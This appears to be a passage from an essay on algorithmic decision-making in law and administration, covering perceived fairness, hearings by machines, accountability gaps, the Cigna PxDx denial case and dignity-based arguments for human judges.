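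The stories varied at random in three other ways. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision. John either had a hearing or didn't, and at a hearing before an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The decider's reasoning was either easy to follow, like a flowchart, or too complex to describe simply. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021, another 5,086 people took part in a second study that used only the bail story.

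Participants rated algorithms 0.47 points lower than humans in the first study and 0.58 points lower in the second. A hearing added about 0.29 points in each study, and reasoning that was easy to follow added about 0.3. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.35 points in the camera story, 0.41 in the bail story and 0.56 in the prison sentence story, but these differences between the stories could easily be due to chance.

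We can work out average ratings for the second study from the published estimates.

| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human decides | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm decides | 4.08 | 4.30 |

If an agency replaces a human with an algorithm, and both decide from the file without a hearing, the rating falls from 4.59 to 4.08. If the algorithm also gives John a hearing, the rating rises to 4.30. That recovers a little less than half of the loss, but is still 0.29 points below the rating for a human who holds no hearing. The difference stopped being significant only when the algorithm held a hearing and its reasoning was easy to follow, while the human did neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". The comparison is relevant to offices that now decide from the file and give no explanation, but not to courts that already hold hearings and explain their decisions.

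Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between what a hearing adds before a human and what it adds before an algorithm. People do see some value in a hearing before a machine, but I would not conclude that they value the two equally. In the first study, a hearing added 0.47 points for humans and 0.13 for algorithms. In the second, it added 0.36 and 0.23. When the two studies are combined and weighted by precision, a hearing adds about 0.17 points more before a human, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

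Participants in the bail study also said how accurate and thorough they thought the decider was, how well it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had had a good chance to speak. From these answers, Chen and colleagues estimated that beliefs about accuracy explain 29.3% of the gap, thoroughness 27.3%, understanding 12.0% and voice only 2.0%.

These shares assume that, once we know who decided and how much a participant trusts the legal authorities, nothing else affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. That is a strong assumption, and nobody can check it. People evidently do care about hearings, since hearings raised the ratings. The figure for voice may be low just because participants thought John had nearly as good a chance to speak to the algorithm as to the judge.

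The figure for accuracy is more revealing because every participant had read that the decider, whether a judge or an algorithm, could predict risk "to a very high degree of accuracy". If they had all fully believed this, beliefs about accuracy could not have explained any of the gap. The experiment was in effect a substitution test in which some participants didn't accept what they were told about accuracy. Much of what looks like a preference for a human hearing may therefore be doubt about whether the machine gets things right. But even if we add up all four shares, nearly a third of the gap remains, which could reflect a preference for humans as such.

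Later studies have found the same gap. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports a study in which 4,250 people in Germany judged decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and admission to a master's degree. Some saw only the outcome, while others also saw an empty statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations, a general list of criteria, or an explanation of how the criteria applied to that person. Individual explanations raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human ones, and largely closed the gap. Waldron's argument would lead us to expect roughly this, because such an explanation treats the person as someone who can follow how a rule applies to them. But the applicants in these scenarios could not respond to the explanation with arguments of their own, so they received only half of what Fuller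 had in mind.

People don't always prefer a human decision-maker, and their preference seems to depend a good deal on which human they expect. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) describes a study in which students thought an algorithm would decide university admissions more fairly than a committee. In another study, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local police department employed too few Black people.

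### Why a survey can't justify much of a human role

Most courts and agencies would keep a human involved in decisions rather than hand them over entirely to an algorithm, and more recent experiments have tested that arrangement. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 observations in total. Participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation before making the final decision.

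Giving a human the final say removed the fairness gap, even when the human's review was minimal. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment with 264 participants, also found that people rated AI decisions as less fair than human ones but rated joint decisions much like human ones.

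Suppose a justice ministry wants human judges only because the public thinks them fair. It handles 100,000 cases a year and can have a judge spend either thirty minutes or one minute on each recommendation. The longer review takes 50,000 hours a year and the shorter one about 1,700. If the public considers the two equally fair, the ministry's reason for wanting judges doesn't justify the longer review. Anyone who thinks the ministry should still choose it must want the judge for something other than public approval, such as catching errors or listening to the defendant.

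A token human check can make a flawed algorithm look legitimate, a danger Chen and colleagues call "human-washing". We therefore can't infer from a high survey rating for "a human decides" that people got a hearing, because they give much the same rating when they got almost no hearing at all.

We should be cautious about this conclusion for three reasons. First, the amount of human work did make a difference in the earlier experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, which covered predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants gave the highest ratings to officials who had a machine's prediction but always analysed the case themselves. Officials who usually relied on the machine alone scored about the same as officials who worked without one, and fully automated decisions scored lowest. Second, participants may have a sensible reason to approve of a brief review if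 they value having someone who could step in when a result looks absurd. Third, all of these participants were reading about a stranger, and someone who faces jail might care much more about whether the judge spends one minute or thirty.

The result for Black liberals shows that an average can obscure who remains unconvinced. That matters if the purpose of a human role is to make decisions acceptable to the people who live under them. I suspect that a human with the final say reassures people only if they trust that human. This would fit the study of red-light cameras, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

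### When a machine does the listening

Rating a story about John Smith is different from being listened to, which Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) came closer to testing in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. Participants described a situation they were dealing with and got a reply from either a person or an AI system. The researchers varied the label on the reply separately from its true source. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

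I think it's too hasty to call the label's effect a prejudice just because the words were equally good whoever wrote them. A kind reply from a friend is partly evidence that the friend has paid attention and cares, and learning that nobody wrote it removes that evidence without changing a word. The student whose essay a computer graded had a similar complaint. But the effect doesn't prove that machines can't listen. People would also feel less heard if someone falsely told them that a human's reply came from a machine, even though a human had read what they wrote.

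Job interviews provide evidence about what people choose. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and they rated the experience about as highly as the others did. Of those who could choose, 78% chose the AI.

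In the transcripts, the AI drew out more job-relevant information than the human interviewers did. This counts against the premise that people are better at bringing out facts, at least in a fairly standard interview. The applicants' choices are harder to interpret, because they may have picked the AI for convenience or because they expected it to judge them less, and they knew little about how a human interview would have gone. They were also choosing only who would interview them, so their choices don't show who they think should decide. Job applicants, like eBay's customers, can go elsewhere if they dislike the process.

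### What a listener has to be able to do

We need a standard for whether a machine can give someone a hearing, and it shouldn't depend on how the person feels afterwards. Fuller's and Waldron's arguments suggest that a listener must take in the person's reasons and be able to change the decision because of them. Many people would add that the listener must understand.

| What the listener must do | How to check | Does a language model meet it? |
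|---|---|---|
| Take in reasons | Change the person's argument and see whether the decision changes when it should | Largely, though appeals to fairness may fail |
| Change the decision | Look at who has the power to decide, and when | Only if the institution gives it that power |
| Understand, in the sense of following what someone means | Ask questions that the person's own words don't answer directly | Largely |
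| Understand, in the sense of grasping what the situation is like for the person | Nobody agrees on a test | Disputed |

To check whether a listener takes in reasons, we could give it two versions of the same file. In one, a claimant explains that she missed an appointment because she was in hospital. In the other, her statement is just as long and emotional but gives no excuse. A good listener will respond much more to the first statement than to the second. We can give human officials the same test. Posner and Saran's war crimes experiment suggests that a language model can do well on this test when the claimant's argument is legal. But the models that Katz and Zamir studied applied the law rigidly, so a claimant who says "the rule covers me, but it would be cruel to apply it here" might not persuade them.

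Chen and colleagues had stronger doubts in 2022. They cited a 2017 test in which researchers added ungrammatical distracting text to passages, and the accuracy of some reading programs fell from over 75% to 7%. A program that fails in this way isn't following the passage. Current language models handle such tricks far better, so the 2017 result is weak evidence about them, but this is still a good kind of test for an agency to run before it lets a system hear cases.

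An interview held after the agency has decided is not a hearing, whether a person or a machine conducts it, because it cannot change the decision. Problems also arise when one party listens and another decides. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, AI listened and humans decided, while in Nevada's unemployment appeals a human listens and a machine drafts the ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court objected to having a caseworker convey the recipient's side of the story to the official. The caseworker had a stake in the outcome, which a summarising program need not have, but the program's summary could still leave out the point that mattered most to the claimant. One remedy is to have the parties confirm the summary before the decision, as the American Arbitration Association does.

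People disagree most about understanding. Chen and colleagues refer to an argument by the philosopher John Searle (1980), who imagined a person in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The answers are perfect, yet the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a program can't understand language merely by manipulating symbols. A common reply is that the room as a whole might understand even if the person doesn't. Chen and colleagues remark that the supposed difference between human and artificial minds seems to rest on little more than philosophical intuition.

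We can ask how much understanding a hearing requires without settling that debate. Imagine a human judge who follows every argument, asks the right questions and changes the decision when the reasons are good, but who has never been poor and feels nothing for the claimant. If the claimant has had a proper hearing, then a hearing requires only the first kind of understanding, which language models largely have. If the claimant still lacks something, it is some kind of recognition by a fellow human being. That is a claim about dignity, and by that standard quite a few human judges would also fail to give a proper hearing.

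None of the experiments measures whether anyone was heard in this sense, and feeling heard is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. An official may read a claimant's letter closely and change the decision because of it, but send a curt standard notice, so the claimant never learns that the letter made a difference. A warm official, or a chatbot that writes warm replies, can leave someone satisfied even though the result was fixed before they spoke. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this danger and imagine long hearings that do nothing to change the machine's decision.

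An agency that wants to know whether it is listening to people should therefore look at its decisions as well as its satisfaction scores. It could take a sample of cases, have independent readers mark the relevant points each person raised, and check whether the written reasons answer them. It could also have the decider record a provisional outcome before the hearing. If hearings almost never change that outcome, even when the independent readers think the person made a good point, nobody is really listening, although people may still rate the procedure as fair.

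## Testing the claim that a person must answer for the decision

A claimant can get a proper hearing, lose because of a mistake, and then find that nobody will explain the decision or correct it. Many people want a human decision-maker mainly so that somebody is accountable when this happens. But "accountable" can mean four things, and not all of them require a person to have judged the case.

One sense of accountability is *answerability*, which means that others can ask a person to explain and justify a decision, and that the person owes them a reply. People also call someone accountable if that person has to pay for the harm a decision causes or deserves blame for it, or if voters or superiors can remove that person from their post over it.

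| What people want | Instrumental reason | Intrinsic claim | Must this person have judged the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who gives reasons when asked | People take more care if they expect to explain themselves, and explanations expose mistakes | The decider owes a reply to the person wronged | Disputed |
| Someone who pays for harm | Organisations that pay for mistakes try to prevent them | Whoever caused the harm owes its repair | No |
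| Someone who deserves blame | Fear of blame discourages carelessness | The person wronged should have someone they can fairly resent | No, if they were careless at an earlier stage |
| Someone whom voters or superiors can remove | Bad deciders lose their power | Those who govern owe citizens some control over them | No |

Fear of blame can make people careful whether or not they deserve the blame. An agency that fired a random clerk after every mistake might end up with more careful clerks, but the clerks it fired wouldn't have deserved to be fired. So the claim that someone should *deserve* the blame is intrinsic, even though blaming people has useful effects.

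To find out what someone wants, we can imagine an agency whose machine makes no more mistakes than its officials did. Whenever the machine wrongly refuses a claim, the agency pays the money with interest within a week but never says what went wrong. This would satisfy a claimant who only wanted compensation. If a claimant still wants to know why it happened, or wants an apology from whoever was at fault, they are asking for an answer or for someone to blame.

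### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machines that learn leave nobody to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle properly and burns their house down, we hold them responsible, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. We hold people responsible for what they can control, and users learn from a product's instructions what they can expect to control.

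Sometimes nobody has enough control to answer for a decision. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned on Mars about which ground is easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, no command from the technician caused the accident. The programmer can say that the program was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gained after landing.

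We can set out the argument like this:

1. Someone deserves blame for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning system's behaviour depends on its data and experience, so neither its makers nor its users know or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. The machine itself can't deserve blame.
4. So when the system makes a wrong decision, there may be nobody who deserves blame for it.

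The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if such a weapon committed a war crime, neither the programmer, nor the commanding officer, nor the machine could fairly be held responsible. He added that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons. This is separate from the argument that killing by machine violates human dignity. Without the premise that someone must be responsible, a gap in blame doesn't give us a reason to require a human. Matthias, by contrast, thought that giving up learning machines was not a realistic option.

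The premise about knowledge and control is too strong. We blame drivers who never check their brakes, even if they didn't know the brakes were worn, because they could have known and should have checked. An organisation that buys a system without testing it can deserve blame in the same way, even though nobody there could have predicted which person the system would wrong.

A human decision-maker gives the person affected someone to blame only if that human was at fault. Suppose an agency's officials wrongly refuse 200 out of 5,000 applicants, and thorough tests suggest that a machine would wrongly refuse only 50. The manager who brings in the machine knows that about 50 people will be wrongly refused, but not who they are. If the change was reasonable, perhaps nobody deserves blame for those refusals. But an official who misjudges a difficult case despite taking proper care doesn't deserve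 blame either, so the 200 people refused by officials may also have had nobody to blame.

The premise about unpredictability is true of particular decisions but often false of error rates. Nevada's employment agency could not have foreseen every ruling its AI tool would draft, but tests on old appeals showed that the tool sometimes cited the wrong law. Anyone who knew that and used it anyway would have been reckless. The premise is more convincing when nobody can foresee even the kind of mistake a system will make. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that users can't set limits to prevent mistakes they don't know a system could make. Language models have this problem to some extent, since an agency can measure how often a model's rulings are wrong without being able to list every way they might go wrong.

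I don't dispute the premise that machines can't deserve blame. Sparrow's reason was that punishing something that can't suffer makes no sense. Even someone who doubts this would probably not feel that an agency had given a claimant justice by reprimanding its software.

The larger problem is that the argument is only about blame. Matthias notes that calling someone "responsible" can mean either that they should be able to explain their intentions when asked or that we can fairly resent or praise them, and treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. But people often owe an explanation or a payment for things they could not have foreseen, so someone may still be accountable in these ways when no one can fairly be blamed.

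### Who could answer if nobody judged the case

The people who design a system, and those who decide to use it, can explain their choices. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer can't fairly be held responsible for a false alarm. Even if that's right, someone chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers, and can give a healthy patient who was frightened by one quite a good explanation.

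Compensation doesn't require fault. Employers commonly have to pay for their staff's mistakes even when management did nothing wrong, and a government could apply a similar rule to machines. This would also give organisations a reason to be careful. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 50 people a year and must pay each of them $2,000. If better checks would prevent 40 of those mistakes, the agency would save $80,000 in compensation, which is more than the checks would cost if their price were $60,000. But if only one in twenty of the people wronged made a claim, the same checks would save just $4,000. The rule works only if people find out they have been wronged and can claim easily.

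Someone can also accept responsibility in advance, as when a minister announces, "I will answer for whatever this system decides." This promise can create a duty to reply, pay compensation or resign, but it can't make the minister deserve blame for a mistake that no reasonable care would have prevented. Similarly, a volunteer who offers to go to prison for someone else's crime doesn't become guilty of it.

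The usual reply is that these arrangements leave nobody who judged the particular case. The minister can explain why the department uses the system, but can only repeat the machine's output when asked why a particular applicant was refused. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2025) argues that many decisions call for human reasoners as well as reasons. Pasquale makes an exception for simple, low-stakes cases, such as an online application for a fishing licence, as long as people can appeal to a person fairly soon afterwards.

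Pasquale relies on an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, about land that a group of First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider people's submissions about the land, but he relied on a summary. One judge said that the minister had "to apply his own mind to the issues", and another said that a mere summary was not enough.

This is a good reason to make ministers read submissions when the law gives them the decision, but it doesn't show that the decider must be human. A person wrote the summary in that case. The minister's mistake was to rely on someone else's view when Parliament had required the minister to form one, and it would have been the same mistake if a machine had written the summary. We still need a reason why a legislature should give the decision to a person.

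Human institutions also answer for decisions without calling on the people who made them. A new minister defends or reverses what a predecessor did, usually after reading the file and forming a view. An official could do the same when someone complains that a machine refused their claim. The official would then have judged the case and could give reasons for upholding the refusal, although these wouldn't explain why the machine refused the claim. So if the person affected is owed an answer from someone who has judged their case, a right to this kind of review largely provides it. The review is less adequate if the decision has already done harm that a later answer can't undo, such as the loss of someone's home.

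### Denials that doctors signed in bulk

A human signature doesn't guarantee that a human judged the case. In March 2023, the American news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation of the health insurer Cigna. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which checked each test or treatment against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna accepted it. If the patient's illness wasn't on the list, the system sent the claim to a doctor to sign the denial.

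Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials. According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would leave less than ten seconds for each even if the doctor did nothing else for eight hours every working day.

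Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

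Policyholders sued Cigna over the denials in July 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits. It also ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna had produced evidence that the system never handled their claims and they had produced none to the contrary. But the court let the other three continue with their complaint about who had made the decisions. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The court held in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

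At that stage the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it has not decided whether the doctors only pushed a button. In August 2026, a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff, leaving two. In a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties then proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by 29 October. The trial is set for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

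Under the ruling, the plaintiffs lost their claim to the money but could still argue that a doctor should have made the decision. People often make these two complaints together, but the second doesn't depend on showing that any denial was medically wrong. Its legal basis is what the plans promised and a California statute that allows only doctors and other competent health professionals to refuse care as unnecessary. The argument sounds like an intrinsic reason for requiring a doctor, but the legislature may well have passed the statute to prevent mistakes.

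The case isn't an example of Matthias's responsibility gap either. PxDx, as ProPublica described it, applied a list that people had written, and Cigna's managers could predict what would happen when they changed it. In 2014, they considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. In an internal presentation, Cigna estimated that it would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. It also noted the risk of "a negative customer experience", but added the test. The people who made that decision had far more knowledge and control than a doctor who signed a batch of denials, and they could explain their decision to anyone whose claim the system refused.

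The people responsible for a denial may rarely have to explain it, because few patients appeal. In a document seen by ProPublica, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) puts the share of policyholders who appeal at roughly 0.2%, and alleges that Cigna used the system partly because it knew nobody would hold it accountable. Out of 300,000 denials, 5% would be 15,000 appeals and 0.2% would be 600.

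### The moral crumple zone

If the former employees are right, the doctors' signatures were *nominal review*, human approval with no real influence on the outcome. Such review can be unfair to the reviewer as well as to the person affected. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the person protects the system and the organisation behind it.

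*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched itself off, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for. The pilots made serious mistakes, but if we attribute the crash only to pilot error, we overlook the people who designed the automation and decided how to train the crew.

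Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, describes office workers in a similar position. Social networks employ moderators to decide whether to remove posts. A machine chooses which posts the moderators see, and the company writes the rules and presses the moderators to work faster. The moderators formally make the decision, but Clyde argues that the executives and engineers who set up the process should be held accountable because they have the power.

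A reviewer in this position may be worse than none. If a machine wrongly refuses a claim with no human involved, people will probably ask who chose the machine. If an official signed the refusal, the inquiry may stop at that official. A human in a crumple zone takes the blame for the algorithm's error, whereas the Kentucky bail judges seem to have used an algorithm to protect themselves from blame.

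The Cigna doctors don't quite fit this description. ProPublica named several of them, but the lawsuit is against the company. Their signatures seem to have let Cigna say that a doctor had made each decision.

### Four questions about one wrong decision

We can test whether signing a decision makes a person answerable for it by finding who signed a decision that turned out to be wrong and asking four questions. Did they know the relevant facts? Could they have decided otherwise? Can they give their own reasons? Do they face any consequence for the mistake?

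ProPublica describes one denial in enough detail to try this. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, had persistent bone pain, and a blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay $350 for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. This was a poor reason, since he could hardly have documented a deficiency without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

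For comparison, Nevada has spent years on a $2.6 million AI tool for unemployment appeals, according to Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), and poor accuracy delayed its introduction. A referee who disagrees with the tool's draft revises it before signing. Under the plan Pasquale describes, the department then investigates the discrepancy.

| | Doctor who signed the first denial | Doctor who upheld it on appeal | Nevada referee who signs a wrong ruling |
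|---|---|---|---|
| Did they know the relevant facts? | No, if the former employees are right | Some of them, since the letter mentions his records | Usually, because they held the hearing |
| Could they have decided otherwise? | In theory, but they would not have known which denials in a batch to stop | Yes | Yes, by revising the draft |
| Can they give their own reasons? | Only that the test and the diagnosis didn't match | Yes, although the reason was poor | Only if they formed a view and didn't just accept the draft's |
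| Do they face any consequence? | Cigna sent doctors monthly scorecards on their speed, which is not a check on mistakes | The independent doctor overruled them | It depends on whether the department follows up wrong rulings |

The second Cigna doctor did much better on this test than the first but still made the wrong decision. The test checks whether a person is accountable for a decision, not whether they are likely to make a good one. One case also can't show how common a problem is. To find that out, an organisation has to measure review times and overrides across many cases.

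Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes a similar check for civil liability, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). Under this proposal, a person controls an AI-assisted decision only if they have the relevant information, understand how the system works, can realistically contradict it, and have the power to intervene. If the person lacks that control, a court should look for whoever controlled the conditions that mattered, rather than automatically blame the company that used or built the system. For the nerve test, that would be the people who changed the list.

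The Nevada referee is most likely to fall short on the question about reasons. A referee who listens to a claimant, decides what the result should be and then uses the draft to save typing can explain the ruling as their own. One who opens the draft first and finds nothing obviously wrong may only be able to explain why they didn't object, even if the ruling is identical. The department's investigation of discrepancies might reveal faults in the tool, or it might make disagreement so much trouble that referees stop disagreeing.

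Pasquale also reports a worry that courts could end up deferring to the tool. A Nevada court that reviews an unemployment ruling can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's. Such deference makes most sense for findings of fact, because the referee heard the witnesses. That reason doesn't apply if the referee merely signed what the tool had concluded about who was telling the truth. Claimants may also not know to raise this. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, complains that they might never learn that AI wrote the ruling.

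### Whether accountability makes reviewers more accurate

The instrumental claim is that people make fewer mistakes if they know they will have to answer for them. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed many experiments and found that this depends on the kind of accountability. People think more carefully and self-critically if they know in advance that they will have to justify themselves to an audience that is well informed, has views they don't know, and cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say that. If they have already committed themselves to a decision, they tend to look for ways to defend it.

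In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Volunteers who had to account for their accuracy or their overall performance showed less automation bias. Those who had to account only for a narrower measure, such as response time, did not benefit in the same way. Cigna's scorecards therefore look particularly unhelpful, since they held doctors to account for speed.

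Judges who face re-election know roughly what many voters want, which is for released defendants not to commit serious crimes. As we saw, the prospect of removal made these judges more willing to follow advice to detain, but did not clearly make them more accurate.

An agency that wants accurate reviewers should therefore tell them beforehand that somebody will examine a random sample of their decisions, including those where they agreed with the machine, and ask them to explain how they reached each one. It should not wait for complaints, because the people who complain are a small and unusual group. There is little direct evidence on whether this works for officials who check rulings drafted by language models, but an agency could test it fairly easily by announcing the examinations to only a random half of its officials.

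### Holding the organisation to account

Some financial regulators have started to doubt that accountability should rest with a person in each case. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that in May 2026, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important. This is sensible if the aim is to prevent mistakes, because a reviewer can correct one denial, but the people who run the system can correct its list and give reviewers enough time to read the files.

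Organisations also make it easy to avoid answering for a decision. According to ProPublica, when some Cigna executives wondered whether such fast denials were legal, the idea went to the legal department, which said it was fine. The managers could then blame the lawyers, the lawyers could blame the doctors who would sign the denials, and the doctors could blame the list. British financial regulation tries to prevent this by making a named senior manager responsible for each important part of a firm's business. Even so, the lawyer David Rundle sees an accountability gap among senior managers who use AI. According to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), he thinks the regulator's latest findings on good practice do little to clarify what it expects of them.

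A named manager can take the blame for a badly chosen system, arrange compensation and lose their job. But van Terheyden objected that the person who had second-guessed his doctor's clinical decision had "no knowledge of me". A senior manager who oversees millions of claims has no knowledge of him either, and could answer him properly only by reading his file or asking someone who had read it.

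## Testing the claim that dignity requires human judgement

When Nick van Terheyden objected that the person who overruled his doctor had "no knowledge of me", he seemed to want more than a correct decision and someone to blame. People often say that such decisions violate human dignity, but the word "dignity" is too vague to settle the matter by itself. Huq cites a survey by the legal scholar Leslie Meltzer Henry, who found that US Supreme Court justices had used the word in five senses, including equality, liberty and the status of an institution. Huq also quotes the philosopher Schopenhauer, who called dignity "the shibboleth of all the perplexed and empty-headed moralists".

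Lawmakers also mix different ideas together. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), lists two objections they have raised in the name of dignity: algorithms lack empathy, and they replace human beings with their "data shadows". These are separate faults, since an official can have empathy but rely on a thin file, or know a great deal about a person but lack empathy.

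It helps to set the word aside and test the more definite claims that people use it to make. Four of them bear on human decisions:

- Nobody should decide what happens to a person by treating them as a statistic.
- Whoever judges a person should grasp what is at stake for them.
- A judge should be someone who could stand in the dock.
- A person who faces punishment should have some chance of mercy.

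### Treating people as statistics

For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a small British city. Each considered 15 invented cases in which a computer had decided against someone, for example by refusing a loan or a promotion. One participant said that a decision about a man was "just simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignored his actual ability. Another thought it unfair to compare a man with other people because "he isn't the same person".

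The participants didn't reject every prediction. One accepted that young men pay more for car insurance because they have more accidents. Another approved of refusing a loan to someone with existing debts, since he had already "proven not to be able to pay it back". So some people seem to object to inferences from what *others* did, but not from a person's own past.

These interviews are good evidence that people have the complaint, but not that a human decision-maker would resolve it. A computer made every decision, so we don't know whether participants would have minded a bank manager who used the same figures. Two follow-up experiments, with 325 and 65 people, measured whether participants thought the process was fair and the outcome deserved. Neither included the questions closest to dignity, because people in early trials had found them hard to interpret when the decider was a computer.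 The technology has also changed since one participant complained of "no sense of negotiation", and a present-day language model can at least discuss the case.

Huq uses the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of treating someone as an individual, which requires the decision-maker to consider all the relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. A language model can meet this standard if it reads the whole file, whereas an official who looks only at the applicant's postcode fails it. A stricter standard would exclude all information about other people, but that would also exclude most human experience. A judge who has seen many young burglars reoffend, and expects the next one to do so, is also generalising from other people, but uses a smaller sample that is harder to check.

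Huq asks why evidence about whole populations, which can justify seatbelt laws, shouldn't also justify a bail decision. A fair answer is that a seatbelt law puts the same small burden on everyone, while a bail decision puts a heavy one on a particular person because of how similar people behaved. But this is an objection to the grounds for jailing someone, so it applies equally to a human judge who relies on them.

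In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because this would treat the passengers as objects. A government minister would have given the order. So a human decision-maker can treat people as objects, and the claim about statistics, even where it is sound, doesn't give us a reason to require a human.

### Judges who understand what they impose

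The claim that a judge should understand what is at stake comes closer to requiring a human judge. A judge who sends someone to prison for ten years should understand what losing ten years means. But language models can describe prison life accurately, and most judges have never served a sentence. If human judges have an advantage, it is probably that they can imagine the loss because they too have a limited number of years and people they would miss.

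Suppose a hospital tells a family of a death through an accurate, tactful automated message. Many people would think the family deserved to hear it from a person, even if the message upset them no more than a doctor would have. This suggests that some occasions call for someone who understands how serious they are. However, the example is about delivering news, and applying the same conclusion to making decisions requires a further argument.

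Human understanding also has a bad side, because the feelings that make one judge hesitate over a harsh sentence can make another vindictive. Solove and Matsumi accept that some human traits cause great problems in decision-making, but argue that the same traits have great virtues. That may be true, but then we have to count the problems along with the virtues.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, offer a more exact account of what a human judge contributes. They think it matters whether the one who judges is also vulnerable to judgement. A juror who convicts someone today could be a defendant next year. Their argument connects this to democracy, roughly as follows:

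1. In a democracy, citizens rule themselves, and no separate class rules over them.
2. To judge someone is to exercise this kind of rule.
3. Those who judge should therefore live under the same threat of judgement as everyone else.
4. A machine can't go to prison, so its verdicts are not self-rule, however accurate they are.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson don't claim that anyone invented juries for this purpose, only that it is one of the best reasons to keep them. They add, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, they say that the argument holds even if machines become better "in every utilitarian sense" (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), which makes it an intrinsic reason.

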